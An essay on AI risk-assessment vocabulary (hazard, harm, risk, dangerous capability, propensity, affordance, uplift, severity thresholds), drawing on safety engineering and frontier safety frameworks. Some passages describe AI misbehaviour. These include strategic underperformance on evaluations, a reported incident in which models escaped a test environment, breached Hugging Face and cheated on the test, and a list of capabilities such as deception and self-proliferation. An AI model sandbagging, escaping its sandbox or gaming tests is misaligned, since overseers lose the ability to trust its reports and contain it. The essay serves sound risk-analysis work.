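# Capabilities, Hazards and Harms as Distinct Terms in AI Risk Assessment

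## The terms and the dispute over them

In artificial intelligence (AI) risk assessment, a capability is something an AI system can do, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm is the injury or damage itself. Safety engineers, who have worked on aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices for decades, distinguish strictly between hazard, harm and risk. The companies that build the most advanced AI models focus instead on "dangerous capabilities" and decide what precautions to take largely by testing for them. Some safety engineers object that this practice conflates concepts that their discipline separates for good reason.

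### Hazard, harm and risk in a kitchen

The plainest vocabulary for describing danger comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, known to engineers as Guide 51. It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". A bottle of corrosive drain cleaner in a sealed cabinet meets that definition because it could burn someone, even if nobody ever touches it.

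Now somebody pours the liquid into an open cup and leaves it on the kitchen table. The liquid is the same, but anyone who reaches for a drink can now come into contact with it. This is a hazardous situation, a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. Then someone knocks the cup over and the liquid runs over a hand. The spill is a hazardous event, meaning an event that can cause harm but does not always do so. The same cup might have tipped into a steel sink and done no damage. Here the harm is the burn. The guide also counts damage to property and the environment as harm, so a ruined tabletop would qualify.

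Risk is a measure assigned to this whole sequence, not a further stage in it. It combines the probability of the harm with its severity. ISO/IEC breaks the probability down into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the kitchen, putting the cup back in the cabinet reduces exposure, a lid makes a spill less likely, and a tap beside the table lets someone rinse a wet hand before the burn goes deep. The risk varies a great deal with these measures, but the hazard stays the same because the liquid is just as corrosive.

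ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a system can be safe and still have hazards. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) applies this definition to AI as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, treats safety as a property of a whole system in its technical, physical and social context, so nobody can judge it from the algorithm alone.

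### What a hazard analysis does

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system in its setting can lead to harm. Engineers carry one out in order to decide on controls. The manufacturer of the drain cleaner might go about it as follows, in an order close to the procedure in ISO/IEC's guide:

1. Set the system's boundary and its use: who will buy the cleaner, what it is for, and which misuses anyone could predict, such as pouring it into a cup.
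2. Identify the hazards, at every stage from the filling line to the discarded bottle.
3. Trace how each hazard could lead to harm, through which situations and events, and to whom.
4. Estimate the risk of each route.
5. Decide whether that risk is tolerable.
6. Where it is not, add controls and go round again.

The controls have an order of priority: first a change of design (a weaker liquid), then guards (a child-resistant cap), then information for the user (a warning label). ISO/IEC justifies this order by experience. Even good guards sometimes fail, people sometimes defeat them, and many users ignore labels, whereas a weaker liquid remains less harmful in all these cases.

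The last step calls for repetition because a control can introduce new hazards. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give the example of engineers who fit a fire suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay and must then ask what happens if that system fails. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have long worked on the assurance of safety-critical software, rank hazard analysis among the hardest and most failure-prone parts of the job. By their account, no accident to a modern aircraft has come from failing to verify that the software met its safety requirements. The accidents have come from requirements that did not deal with all the hazards. Their main illustration is the Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a reading from one sensor. The developers had not properly dealt with the likelihood of a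 fault in that sensor or its consequences.

An autopilot is built for use in an aeroplane, but the developer of a general-purpose language model cannot easily carry out even the first step, because other companies will build the model into products that do not exist yet, for users the developer will never meet. Habli argues that this generality, which developers often present as a selling point, makes it harder to produce concrete safety evidence before release, when such evidence is most useful. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that whoever builds the application must carry out the early steps. They accept that the developer of the underlying model could plausibly consider worst cases, and they read the safety commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 as an attempt to do that.

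### How developers test for dangerous capabilities

Many of the companies have turned such commitments into a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how they will test their most advanced models and which safeguards the results will trigger. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, started from the detailed policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR has since counted twelve developers with such a policy, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

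The frameworks share a basic mechanism. A developer first describes its threat models, meaning who or what could cause severe harm, by what route and with what means. These include biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or automate AI research. For each threat model, the developer sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework requires further safeguards or a halt. The developer then runs capability evaluations to find out whether a model is approaching the threshold.

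Capability has a fairly settled working meaning. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it as the range of tasks or functions a system can perform and how competently it performs them. For testing, what matters is what the model can do when it is prompted well and given suitable tools, whether or not it ever does so in practice. According to METR, evaluators therefore try to elicit everything the model is capable of, and they test during training as well as before and after release. A poor test can miss an ability the model has. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it successfully on a particular occasion. A model's propensity is how readily it does something of its own accord, and measuring that requires different tests.

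METR's template for frameworks includes a typical threshold, the ability to enable someone without technical expertise to develop, acquire or deploy a chemical or biological weapon. No developer can test this directly, so evaluators use tasks that stand in for parts of the work. For example, they might ask the model to help with laboratory protocols in virology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that leading models have already surpassed experts with doctorates at this skill. If the results put the model near the threshold, the developer has to protect it better against theft and restrict what the released version will help with.

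By design, all of this can happen before the model is released and before anyone has been hurt. A test result on virology protocols therefore describes only the model. It does not show who will have access to the model, whether any of those people wants a weapon, what materials they could get, or who might stop them.

### The objection

The complaint about vocabulary is older than the dispute over thresholds. In March 2023, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf noted in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper she wrote for the security firm Trail of Bits, that AI researchers often use "hazards", "risks" and "threats" interchangeably, although the words mean different things in the fields they come from. She defined hazards as conditions that can result in a system producing harm or other undesirable effects, and risk in terms of the probability and severity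 of a hazard becoming reality. Threats belong mainly to security, where an undesirable event can affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system.

Her worked example of a hazard is a language model that generates biased text in ways that disproportionately harm or benefit particular groups. She rates its risk in the style of a military safety standard, with a "critical" severity and an "occasional" likelihood, between one in a thousand and one in ten. This hazard is something the model does to people, whereas an entry in a frontier safety framework would be something it could do. She was mostly concerned with researchers who equated safety with "value alignment", the project of making AI systems pursue human goals, and with loose borrowing of engineers' techniques, and had not yet turned to capability tests. She worried that borrowed terms imply compliance with established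 safety practice and so give people a false sense of safety.

Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West (2025) applied the argument to capability evaluations in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper on armed forces' use of general-purpose models. Both were then at the AI Now Institute, a research institute critical of the AI industry. Defence has long-standing procedures for showing that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use, and Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of replacing these procedures with broad capability testing. They argue that the findings of such tests are not hazards or failure modes in the engineers' sense, because they are specific neither to a context nor to safety, and that describing these findings as safety risks undermines the techniques that critical systems depend on. They grant that applying systematic safety thinking to capability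 evaluations can be constructive.

Stated without the military setting, the objection is that a dangerous capability is neither a hazard nor a harm. A capability is a property of a model, a hazard belongs to a system in a setting, and harm is something that people, property or the environment suffer. A dangerous capability is at most a precondition, which must be in place for harm to come about by a given route but does not bring harm about alone.

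Other specialists have come close to this position without fully adopting it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find that AI researchers' safety arguments for advanced models focus squarely on capabilities, and want these arguments to start by identifying hazards and hazardous events. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, write that capability assessments concern what models can do and cannot express risk by themselves.

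Whether the objection succeeds depends a good deal on which definition of hazard one uses. ISO/IEC defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", which includes the liquid in the sealed cabinet, and a developer could argue that a model able to help with weapons is in much the same position. Khlaaf defines a hazard as a condition that can result in a system producing harm. The *International AI Safety Report* defines it as an event or activity, which would exclude the liquid.

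Usage remains mixed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* presents the testing of dangerous capabilities as a way to assess "certain hazards", and METR's template lists help with chemical and biological weapons under the heading "hazardous capabilities". Engineers also mix the terms. Feakins and colleagues carefully set out Guide 51's definitions, but their own case study gives "CBRN capabilities" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) as an example of a hazardous event, although a capability is not an event.

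Developers' threat models do describe paths from capability to harm, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces one set of criteria that requires an identifiable causal pathway to a severe harm. A critic can reply that identifying one plausible pathway is a much smaller job than a hazard analysis, which involves finding as many pathways as possible and assessing how likely each one is.

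The choice of words matters because readers can take a term for an early link in the chain from capability to harm as a description of the whole chain. Someone who reads that a model has a "hazardous capability" may conclude that harm is near, even though nobody has examined the later links. It is at least as easy to assume that a model below every threshold is safe, when it could still cause harm in ways that don't involve the tested capabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby mention invented answers from systems in everyday use and poor work by systems that people trusted too much, neither of which requires a malicious user.

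The confusion also makes it harder to choose controls. Ziosi and colleagues point out that when a developer ties its safeguards to capability levels instead of concrete accident scenarios, it is harder to justify those safeguards or judge how strong they should be. They add that developers' frameworks pay less systematic attention to the setting where people will use a model and to its affordances, the tools and permissions that let a capability take effect. In the kitchen, a household that knows the liquid is corrosive has reason to be careful with it, but can't decide from that alone whether to buy a lock, a lid or a tap by the table.

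## What counts as a harm

The definition of harm in Guide 51 has widened with each edition. ISO/IEC's first edition covered physical injury and damage to health or property. The 1999 edition added damage to the environment. Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, still uses that version, which begins "physical injury or damage to the health of people". In 2014 ISO/IEC dropped the word "physical". The foreword doesn't single out this change, but the new wording matters for software used mainly for conversation, because it is now harder to argue that a mental breakdown is not an injury.

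The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines risk much as ISO/IEC does, but it does not define harm. The closest it comes is a list of what makes an incident serious, which *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reproduces. The list includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. An employer whose software illegally screened out applicants by ethnicity could therefore have a serious incident even if no one was injured.

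Perset and Aranda wrote their paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which wanted governments to report AI accidents in the same terms. They define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and an AI hazard as one that "could plausibly lead" to an incident. Their list of harms is longer than the guide's, and includes mental health under health, hate speech under human rights, and damage to a company's reputation under property. Training a model on proprietary text could infringe copyright and so count as an incident before anyone has used the model.

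Suppose someone uses a chatbot to flood a country with invented news stories before an election. Nobody is injured and nothing is broken, so it is hard to find a harm under Guide 51. Under the OECD's list, it is harm to critical infrastructure in countries that classify elections as such, and harm to communities elsewhere.

The definitions also differ over whether harm must already have happened. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, in a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, distinguishes the "real-world harm" that general-purpose AI already causes from "further risks that have not yet materialized". Perset and Aranda separate actual from potential harm in their main text, but an annex calls harm an umbrella concept that covers both. If the definition of an incident used the annex's sense, every hazard would count as an incident,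 because every hazard leads to potential harm. To keep the two terms distinct, harm has to mean injury or damage that someone or something has actually suffered.

### An answer, a near miss and an ability

Three things are often called harms without meeting that definition, and the example of the kitchen drain cleaner can be used to test them. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that bleach will make the cleaner work faster. If the cleaner is acidic, mixing the two releases chlorine, a poisonous gas. A user who follows the advice, breathes the gas and ends up in hospital has suffered harm.

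Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice that involves bleach, but the user has no bleach and closes the chat. A tester would still be right to mark the answer as a failure, because other people will get the same answer and some of them will have bleach. But to work out the number of injuries from the number of dangerous answers, someone would have to find out how many readers follow the advice and what happens to them.

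Some outputs cause harm without anyone acting on them. If a chatbot answers a suicidal teenager with contempt, reading the reply may make the teenager worse. "Harmful output" is therefore sometimes a literal description, but only if someone has suffered. The choice of definition matters here again. Under Guide 51, the teenager's distress counts once it damages health, while the OECD would also count hate speech or a ruined reputation.

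A near miss is a hazardous event that goes further along the chain but causes no harm. The user pours in the bleach, smells the gas, opens a window and leaves the room unhurt. Perset and Aranda class near misses as AI hazards because they could have led to an incident. This avoids counting them as harms, but their hazard category also includes circumstances in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A total of "AI hazards" would therefore mix accidents that almost happened with ones that somebody thinks plausible, which are very different evidence about how often things go wrong.

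Finally, suppose the chatbot correctly explains that the mixture is poisonous. The user is now better able to gas a neighbour or to avoid gassing the household, but no one has been harmed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, covers a more serious version of this case. A model reaches the second of the framework's three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks if it can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. This is uplift, an improvement in what a person can do with the model over what they could do without it. A model can reach the tier even if nobody has made a weapon or tried to. OpenAI also distinguishes the abilities in its tiers from harm, saying that they "could meaningfully increase risk of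 severe harm".

### Severity floors

Developers who worry mainly about catastrophe add a severity floor, an amount of damage below which an outcome does not count as severe. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* gave the same dollar figure but referred only to the severe harm or death of "many individuals". OpenAI added the threshold of thousands of people in the revision it announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

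The wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may change again. The Free Press Journal reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting it (*OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). But *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of 1 September 2026, still linked to the 2025 revision when it placed a model called Astra at the framework's critical level for cybersecurity.

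Other thresholds for catastrophe are much lower. A 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and co-authors on how to argue that an advanced AI system is safe sets the threshold at "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths", as quoted by Feakins and colleagues. The number of deaths is of the same order as in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the financial damage is about a hundredth as large. OpenAI's governance framework sets a lower threshold for deaths, defining catastrophe as more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damage or losses from a single incident. OpenAI explains that this document follows California's and the EU's legal requirements, and that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. An accident that killed 60 people would therefore meet the governance framework's threshold for deaths but fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's.

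If the deaths and dollars in each of these thresholds were meant to be equally bad, Clymer and co-authors' floor would value a life at roughly $1 million, the governance framework's at roughly $20 million and the Preparedness Framework's at roughly $100 million. None of the documents claims that the two halves are equivalent, and the last one counts grave injuries as well as deaths. Still, the values are so far apart that the thresholds probably don't measure the same quantity. Other companies' thresholds are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that thresholds often rely on words like "severe" without a measurable condition.

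The phrase "from a single incident" may also exclude large losses made up of many small ones. A model that helped criminals steal $500 from each of four million people would cause $2 billion of losses, but perhaps in no single incident. Perset and Aranda worded their definitions so that a "series of events" can qualify, because small incidents may add up to a serious one.

### The misspecified goal

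Feakins and colleagues think severity floors are a poor fit for hazard analysis. Their example is goal misspecification, which they regard as a well-established hazard. It occurs when developers train a system towards a goal other than the one intended. If the fault appears in some systems and not others, they ask, does it become a hazardous event only once the damage reaches billions of dollars, once someone could reasonably foresee a certain number of deaths, or once the system is superintelligent and scheming? They also ask who decides.

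In a hypothetical case, a developer trains maintenance software to keep the number of reported faults low, and the software learns that fewer inspections produce fewer reports. A bakery and an electricity company both buy it. The bakery's oven breaks down and burns a batch of bread, while the electricity company's transformers fail in a very cold week and thousands of people die. If only damage above a minimum severity made something a hazard, the electricity company's software would have a hazard and the bakery's would not, although both have the same fault. Nobody could identify the hazard until the damage was done, which would be too late to choose controls.

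Defenders of floors can reply that a floor sets priorities and does not define harm. OpenAI more or less says this in the footnote that contains its definition. It says that its safeguards also address many harms below that level, and that it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention "commensurate with their magnitude". Feakins and colleagues also note that some definitions leave out lesser harms to focus the analysis. ISO/IEC's terms are compatible with this reply. Because risk takes severity into account, the same hazard can carry a small risk in a bakery and an enormous one in a power grid. As long as the floor applies to potential rather than actual damage, a fault stays in the same category whatever its outcome.

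OpenAI's conduct partly supports the reply. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would handle some risks outside the revised framework through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by monitoring use after release. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No report put the damage near hundreds of billions of dollars, but OpenAI still tightened its monitoring and paused some training. According to the Free Press Journal, the company maintained that the new measures were not solely a response to the breach.

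I think that answers the puzzle about definitions well, but it is a weaker defense of a search that begins with the severity floor. Analysts can't tell that a misspecified goal belongs above the floor until someone traces what it could do in a power grid. An analyst who looks only for ways to kill thousands of people may never examine a fault that has so far only burned some bread.

### How far the word should stretch

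While floors narrow attention to the largest harms, many researchers and governments have been widening the range of things a safe AI system must not do. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe this as "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual spread of a harm-related word to milder cases and new kinds of case. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by stronger children against weaker ones, and now also covers single acts, adults at work and messages online.

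Fearnley and Habli start from traditional safety engineering, which deals with harm to health, property and the environment. Its idea of health already included severe psychological injury, such as trauma. They argue that safety in AI has expanded to milder effects on mood and wellbeing, and to two other kinds of harm, social injustice and human extinction. People who complain about this expansion usually have social questions in mind, so it is easy to overlook that many engineers' idea of safety had as little to do with extinction as with biased hiring.

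The case for including psychological harm is fairly strong. Fearnley and Habli cite research linking regular chatbot use to distress and dependence in some cases, and point out that an effect that is mild for most people may be serious for a vulnerable minority. Engineers already have a concept for such people, the "vulnerable consumer", which Guide 51 defines as someone at greater risk because of factors such as age, literacy, or physical or mental condition. The main practical difficulty is that current laws do not define psychological harm, which makes it hard to establish which risks cause it.

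Fearnley and Habli see two benefits in a wider concept of safety. Risk assessments would cover more of what AI systems do to people, and developers would have to state which harms they mean when they claim that a system is safe. They also report objections. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the trend to asking the US workplace safety agency to also prevent discrimination and look after laid-off workers. Both fear that a field responsible for everything will do nothing properly. Fearnley and Habli take no side on whether the expansion is progress overall.

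*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and seven others, 2025) proposes a limit on what to count as harm. It would add psychological harm, partly because social media showed how much of it a technology can do, but leave out systemic harm, which it says presents intractable practical challenges for current safety methods. The difficulty is that a hazard analysis traces how particular events injure particular people, while a slow loss of trust in elections has no obvious starting event and no particular victims to count.

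The line between specific and systemic harms is not always clear. Coleman, Baldridge and Sandhu, in *The terminology of AI regulation*, include socio-political damage in harm, though they also warn that over-extended words lose their meaning. Their "clear example of AI risk in action" is a recruiting tool at Amazon that favoured men over women. By their account this had already happened, so it is a harm and no longer just a risk. Discrimination is a standard example of a systemic harm, yet any woman whom the tool ranked below a less qualified man suffered a specific loss that an analyst could trace to the tool.

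## What a dangerous capability is

A model can have a capability it has never used, so claims about capabilities are harder to check than claims about what a model has done. Amazon's recruiting tool, for example, ranked real applicants, so anyone with the rankings could check how it had treated women.

Philosophers often analyse human abilities with a conditional. A woman can swim if she would swim were she to try, even if she hasn't been near water for years. Some have adapted this analysis to AI models, proposing that a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever an attempt at that task best explains its output. The conditions include the wording of the prompt, the tools connected to the model and the settings that govern how it produces text. A model "attempts" a task when "the model is doing this task" predicts its output better than any rival description,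 whether or not the model wants anything.

The account requires reliability because a program that strings words together at random will eventually produce a correct proof, which doesn't show that it can do mathematics. It mentions attempts because a model can give a right answer without attempting the task. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to answer 56 to every question and then asks for seven times eight. The answer is correct, but the chatbot hasn't multiplied. A tester can show this by asking for seven times nine, which should change the answer, and by rewording the original question, which should not. Memorised answers cause the same problem. Researchers found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had largely memorised a well-known set of test questions about cause and effect, so a high score on that set was poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

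### Why a failed test proves little

On this account, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions, so finding one such set is enough to establish the capability. A failure is much weaker evidence that the capability is absent, because the model might succeed under other conditions. The prompt may have been unclear, the model may have refused, or it may have needed a tool that the tester had not connected. Elicitation means finding the conditions that bring out what a model can do. Some techniques, such as showing the model a few solved examples, mainly steer it to the right task. Others, such as having it write out its reasoning before it answers, make an attempt more likely to succeed.

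Elicitation can change test results a lot. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites a 2024 METR finding that differences in elicitation changed results on certain multi-step tasks with tools much more than differences between model versions did. According to the audit, a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

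A developer's own result is therefore a lower bound, as *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI for cyberattacks, puts it. Outsiders with more computing power, or better software around the model, may get more out of the model. The paper describes capability as "elicited, not intrinsic", which isn't quite right on the conditional account. If an outsider gets a model to do something that the developer's testers could not, that is new evidence of a capability the model already had. Either way, developers should follow the paper's advice to publish their results as lower bounds and disclose how they ran the tests. But a result is a lower bound only if the successes were genuine, and a model that has memorised the answers gets a score that is too high.

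Models can also underperform strategically on the tests meant to measure them. The conditional account deals with this in principle, since a deliberately wrong answer is not an attempt at the task, but such answers are hard to spot in practice. For example, a model could work out every sum correctly and then add one. Its answers would change when the numbers change and stay the same when the wording changes, so it would look exactly like a model that is trying to add and can't. Telling the two apart may require examining the computation inside the model.

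### The engineers' sense of the word

Systems engineers use "capability" differently, to mean the ability to execute a specified course of action given a set of requirements, as Khlaaf and Myers West point out in a footnote. The requirements come first, and the engineers then have to show that the system meets them. Khlaaf and Myers West illustrate this approach with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against particular airworthiness requirements and have no standard assessment for vehicles in general.

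An AI evaluator looking for a dangerous capability needs only one set of conditions in which the model succeeds. The requirements for an aircraft's fire suppression system, by contrast, might state how fast it must put out a fire and at which temperatures and altitudes, and it has to work at all of them. A model that can write a working attack program only when an expert words the request in a particular way could therefore have the capability in the evaluator's sense but fail any sensible engineering requirement.

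The two definitions differ because engineers worry that a system will fail when someone depends on it, while evaluators worry that it will work for a patient attacker. A military buyer who treats a high score on an attack test as proof that the model will perform in the field has confused the two, and Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about general benchmarks in defence is largely about that mistake. The engineers' definition is also limited, because many of the abilities that worry AI developers emerged in training without anyone intending or specifying them. An evaluator therefore has to make up both the task and the pass mark afterwards.

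### One skill in a dental clinic

Capability is easily confused with propensity, affordance and uplift, but a single skill, finding flaws in software, can illustrate all four. Suppose a dental clinic's online booking system has a flaw that lets strangers read patients' records. A model has the relevant capability if it would reliably find flaws of this kind when given the code and a well-worded request, even if it has never processed the clinic's software.

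A model's propensity is how readily it uses the skill. This includes whether it starts probing the records when the clinic's web designer asks it only to change the colour of the booking page, and whether it helps or refuses when a stranger asks it to break in. Companies train chatbots to refuse requests like the stranger's, which lowers the propensity but usually leaves the capability intact, so a cleverly worded prompt can still bring it out. If the training worked so well that no prompt could, the conditional account would face a problem, because it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet nobody could get it to try and most people would probably say it had lost the ability.

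An affordance is something in the setting that lets the skill take effect, such as a copy of the clinic's code or a connection to its server. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, uses affordances to distinguish three kinds of capability. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do with the affordances it has now. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it could get for itself. A model with no network connection has the absolute capability to copy the clinic's records but not the contextual one. If it has a connection but no password, and an employee has left the password in a public file, copying the records is a reachable capability.

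Giving a system more affordances expands its contextual and reachable capabilities but doesn't change its absolute capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend an audit whenever a developer proposes to expand a system's affordances. This includes a public release, because they count the number of people who interact with a system as an affordance. Training on a fixed body of text, by contrast, may greatly increase a model's absolute capabilities, even though all the model can do during that training is predict the next piece of text.

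Absolute capabilities allow for any hypothetical affordance, so they include tasks that a model's tools or helpers do for it. In one of their examples, they suggest that GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but that the addition is reachable if it can browse the web and find a calculator. Six-digit addition must then also be an absolute capability of GPT-4, even though the calculator does the adding. By the same reasoning, a model that can send email is absolutely capable of anything a helpful expert would do on request. A claim about what a model can do in principle is therefore of little use unless it states which tools and helpers it assumes.

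Uplift depends on the person using the model as well as the model itself. To measure it, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing people with only conventional tools, the model alone, and people with the model. The uplift ratio is the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it.

Suppose testers plant 40 flaws in a copy of the booking software. A novice with ordinary tools finds 2, the model alone finds 24, and the novice with the model finds 26. The uplift ratio is 26 ÷ 2 = 13. An expert finds 25 alone and 30 with the model, a ratio of 1.2. The model is equally capable in both cases, but it helps the novice far more than the expert. The novice contributes little when working with the model, since the two together find only 2 more flaws than the model finds alone.

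The ratio doesn't reflect the absolute size of an improvement. Going from 1 flaw to 5 gives the same ratio as going from 8 to 40, though the second would be much worse for the clinic. The ratio is also infinite if the unaided group finds nothing, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made someone newly capable of harm. In a small trial of a hard task, however, an unaided group could score zero by bad luck. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for trials with enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, which reduces this problem but is expensive.

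Uplift and capability can also exist without each other. A model might find every flaw but provide no uplift because a free scanner finds them too. Another might be unable to write a working attack by itself but explain enough for an inexperienced programmer to finish one.

### Where "dangerous" came from

So far the clinic's example contains a skill, a tendency to use it, a connection and a person who benefits. None of these settles when the skill deserves to be called dangerous. An influential early answer came from Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper led by researchers at Google DeepMind with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. They wanted developers to ask whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm and, separately, whether it has a propensity to do so. For the first question they drew up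 a list of nine dangerous capabilities:

- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness, which includes telling a test from real use
- self-proliferation, which includes breaking out of the system that hosts the model

Most of the dangerous capabilities listed by Shevlane and colleagues are useful for attacking or influencing people, and some would help a system evade human oversight. The researchers deliberately left out generally useful abilities such as browsing the internet, though they acknowledged that these could also be relevant. But the list includes long-horizon planning, which is as useful for organising a wedding as for organising an attack, so the nature of the skill can't be the reason it was included.

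Their rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, "assuming misuse and/or misalignment". Misalignment means that the system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The rule combines two conditionals, that the model would succeed if it tried, and that its success would be enough for extreme harm if somebody misused it or it was misaligned. Assuming the worst is a reasonable precaution for a developer who can't know who the users will be.

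Two remarks elsewhere in the paper make "sufficient" look doubtful, though. One is that users can sometimes supply a missing capability themselves or hire someone who has it, so a skilled team might need only part of what is on the list. The other is that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail, so an incompetent team might fail even with everything on the list.

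Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used the phrase in a proposal for regulation, *Frontier AI Regulation*. They defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have dangerous capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". They conceded that the threshold for "sufficiently dangerous" was unclear and that their definition was not precise enough for a regulator to use. One of their examples is a model that allows a non-expert to design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons. Because the example specifies a non-expert, helping a chemist do the same would not count as that capability. Another example, evading human control through deception, involves no user. They also excluded narrow models, such as one built to search for toxic molecules, even if those were dangerous, because more targeted rules might suit them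 better. To some extent, their category reflects what they thought a particular kind of regulator should supervise.

### Dangerous to whom, and where

In 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published a more explicit answer in Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. The paper starts from the observation that an impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous. Musheno considers a skill dangerous if it substantially loosens one of the constraints on a plausible route to harm. The danger is significant if more people can then cause the harm, or if people can cause it much faster, on a larger scale, more reliably or with less chance of being noticed.

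Musheno compares a harmful outcome to a gate and a person's resources to a ladder. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is for that person to achieve, not how bad it would be. Everyone already has some rungs, perhaps money, training or a laboratory, and a model may add others. A model that can explain uranium enrichment doesn't supply centrifuges, so the top of the gate stays far out of reach for most people.

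Recent work on viruses that infect bacteria shows how much the danger of a capability depends on who uses it. According to CSIS, researchers used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for such viruses, built and tested nearly 300 of them, and found 16 that worked. They needed specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. A similar ability might remove a real constraint for a hostile group with a well-equipped laboratory, but it would do very little for someone working in a garage.

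*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, starts from the premise that defining a dangerous capability requires a threat model. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) suggests that one way to find the level at which a capability becomes dangerous is to compare it with what hostile actors can already do. By this measure, a capability can stop being dangerous without any change in the model, because other tools have caught up. A series of releases could also add up to a large change while each looks harmless compared with the one before. Keeping the comparison point fixed, like the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's governance framework, avoids the second problem.

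An account based on actors is hardest to apply to a system that needs no malicious user. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS allows for such cases by treating the model itself as a possible actor. The breach still depended on the setting, because the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability. In a properly sealed environment, the same models would not have breached Hugging Face, even though their absolute capabilities would have been the same.

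A capability is a property of a model with stated equipment, whereas "dangerous" describes a relation between the model, an actor and a setting. "Poisonous" also depends on the species, since chocolate is poisonous to dogs, but someone warning a friend about a death cap mushroom doesn't need to add "to humans". "Dangerous capability" likewise works as shorthand as long as everyone has the same actor and setting in mind.

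Without an AI model that finds software flaws, a thief who wants a dental clinic's records has to be an expert or pay one. If the model removes that constraint, its skill at finding flaws is dangerous with respect to the thief, even if the clinic's technician has the same model. Whether patients end up worse off is a separate question. Anderljung and colleagues thought that automated flaw-finding could eventually help defenders more than attackers, provided that defenders fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them.

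That condition is hard to meet. CSIS reports that the systems in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software but produced only 11 patches. A patch also does nothing until someone installs it. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, but only after the breach had happened.

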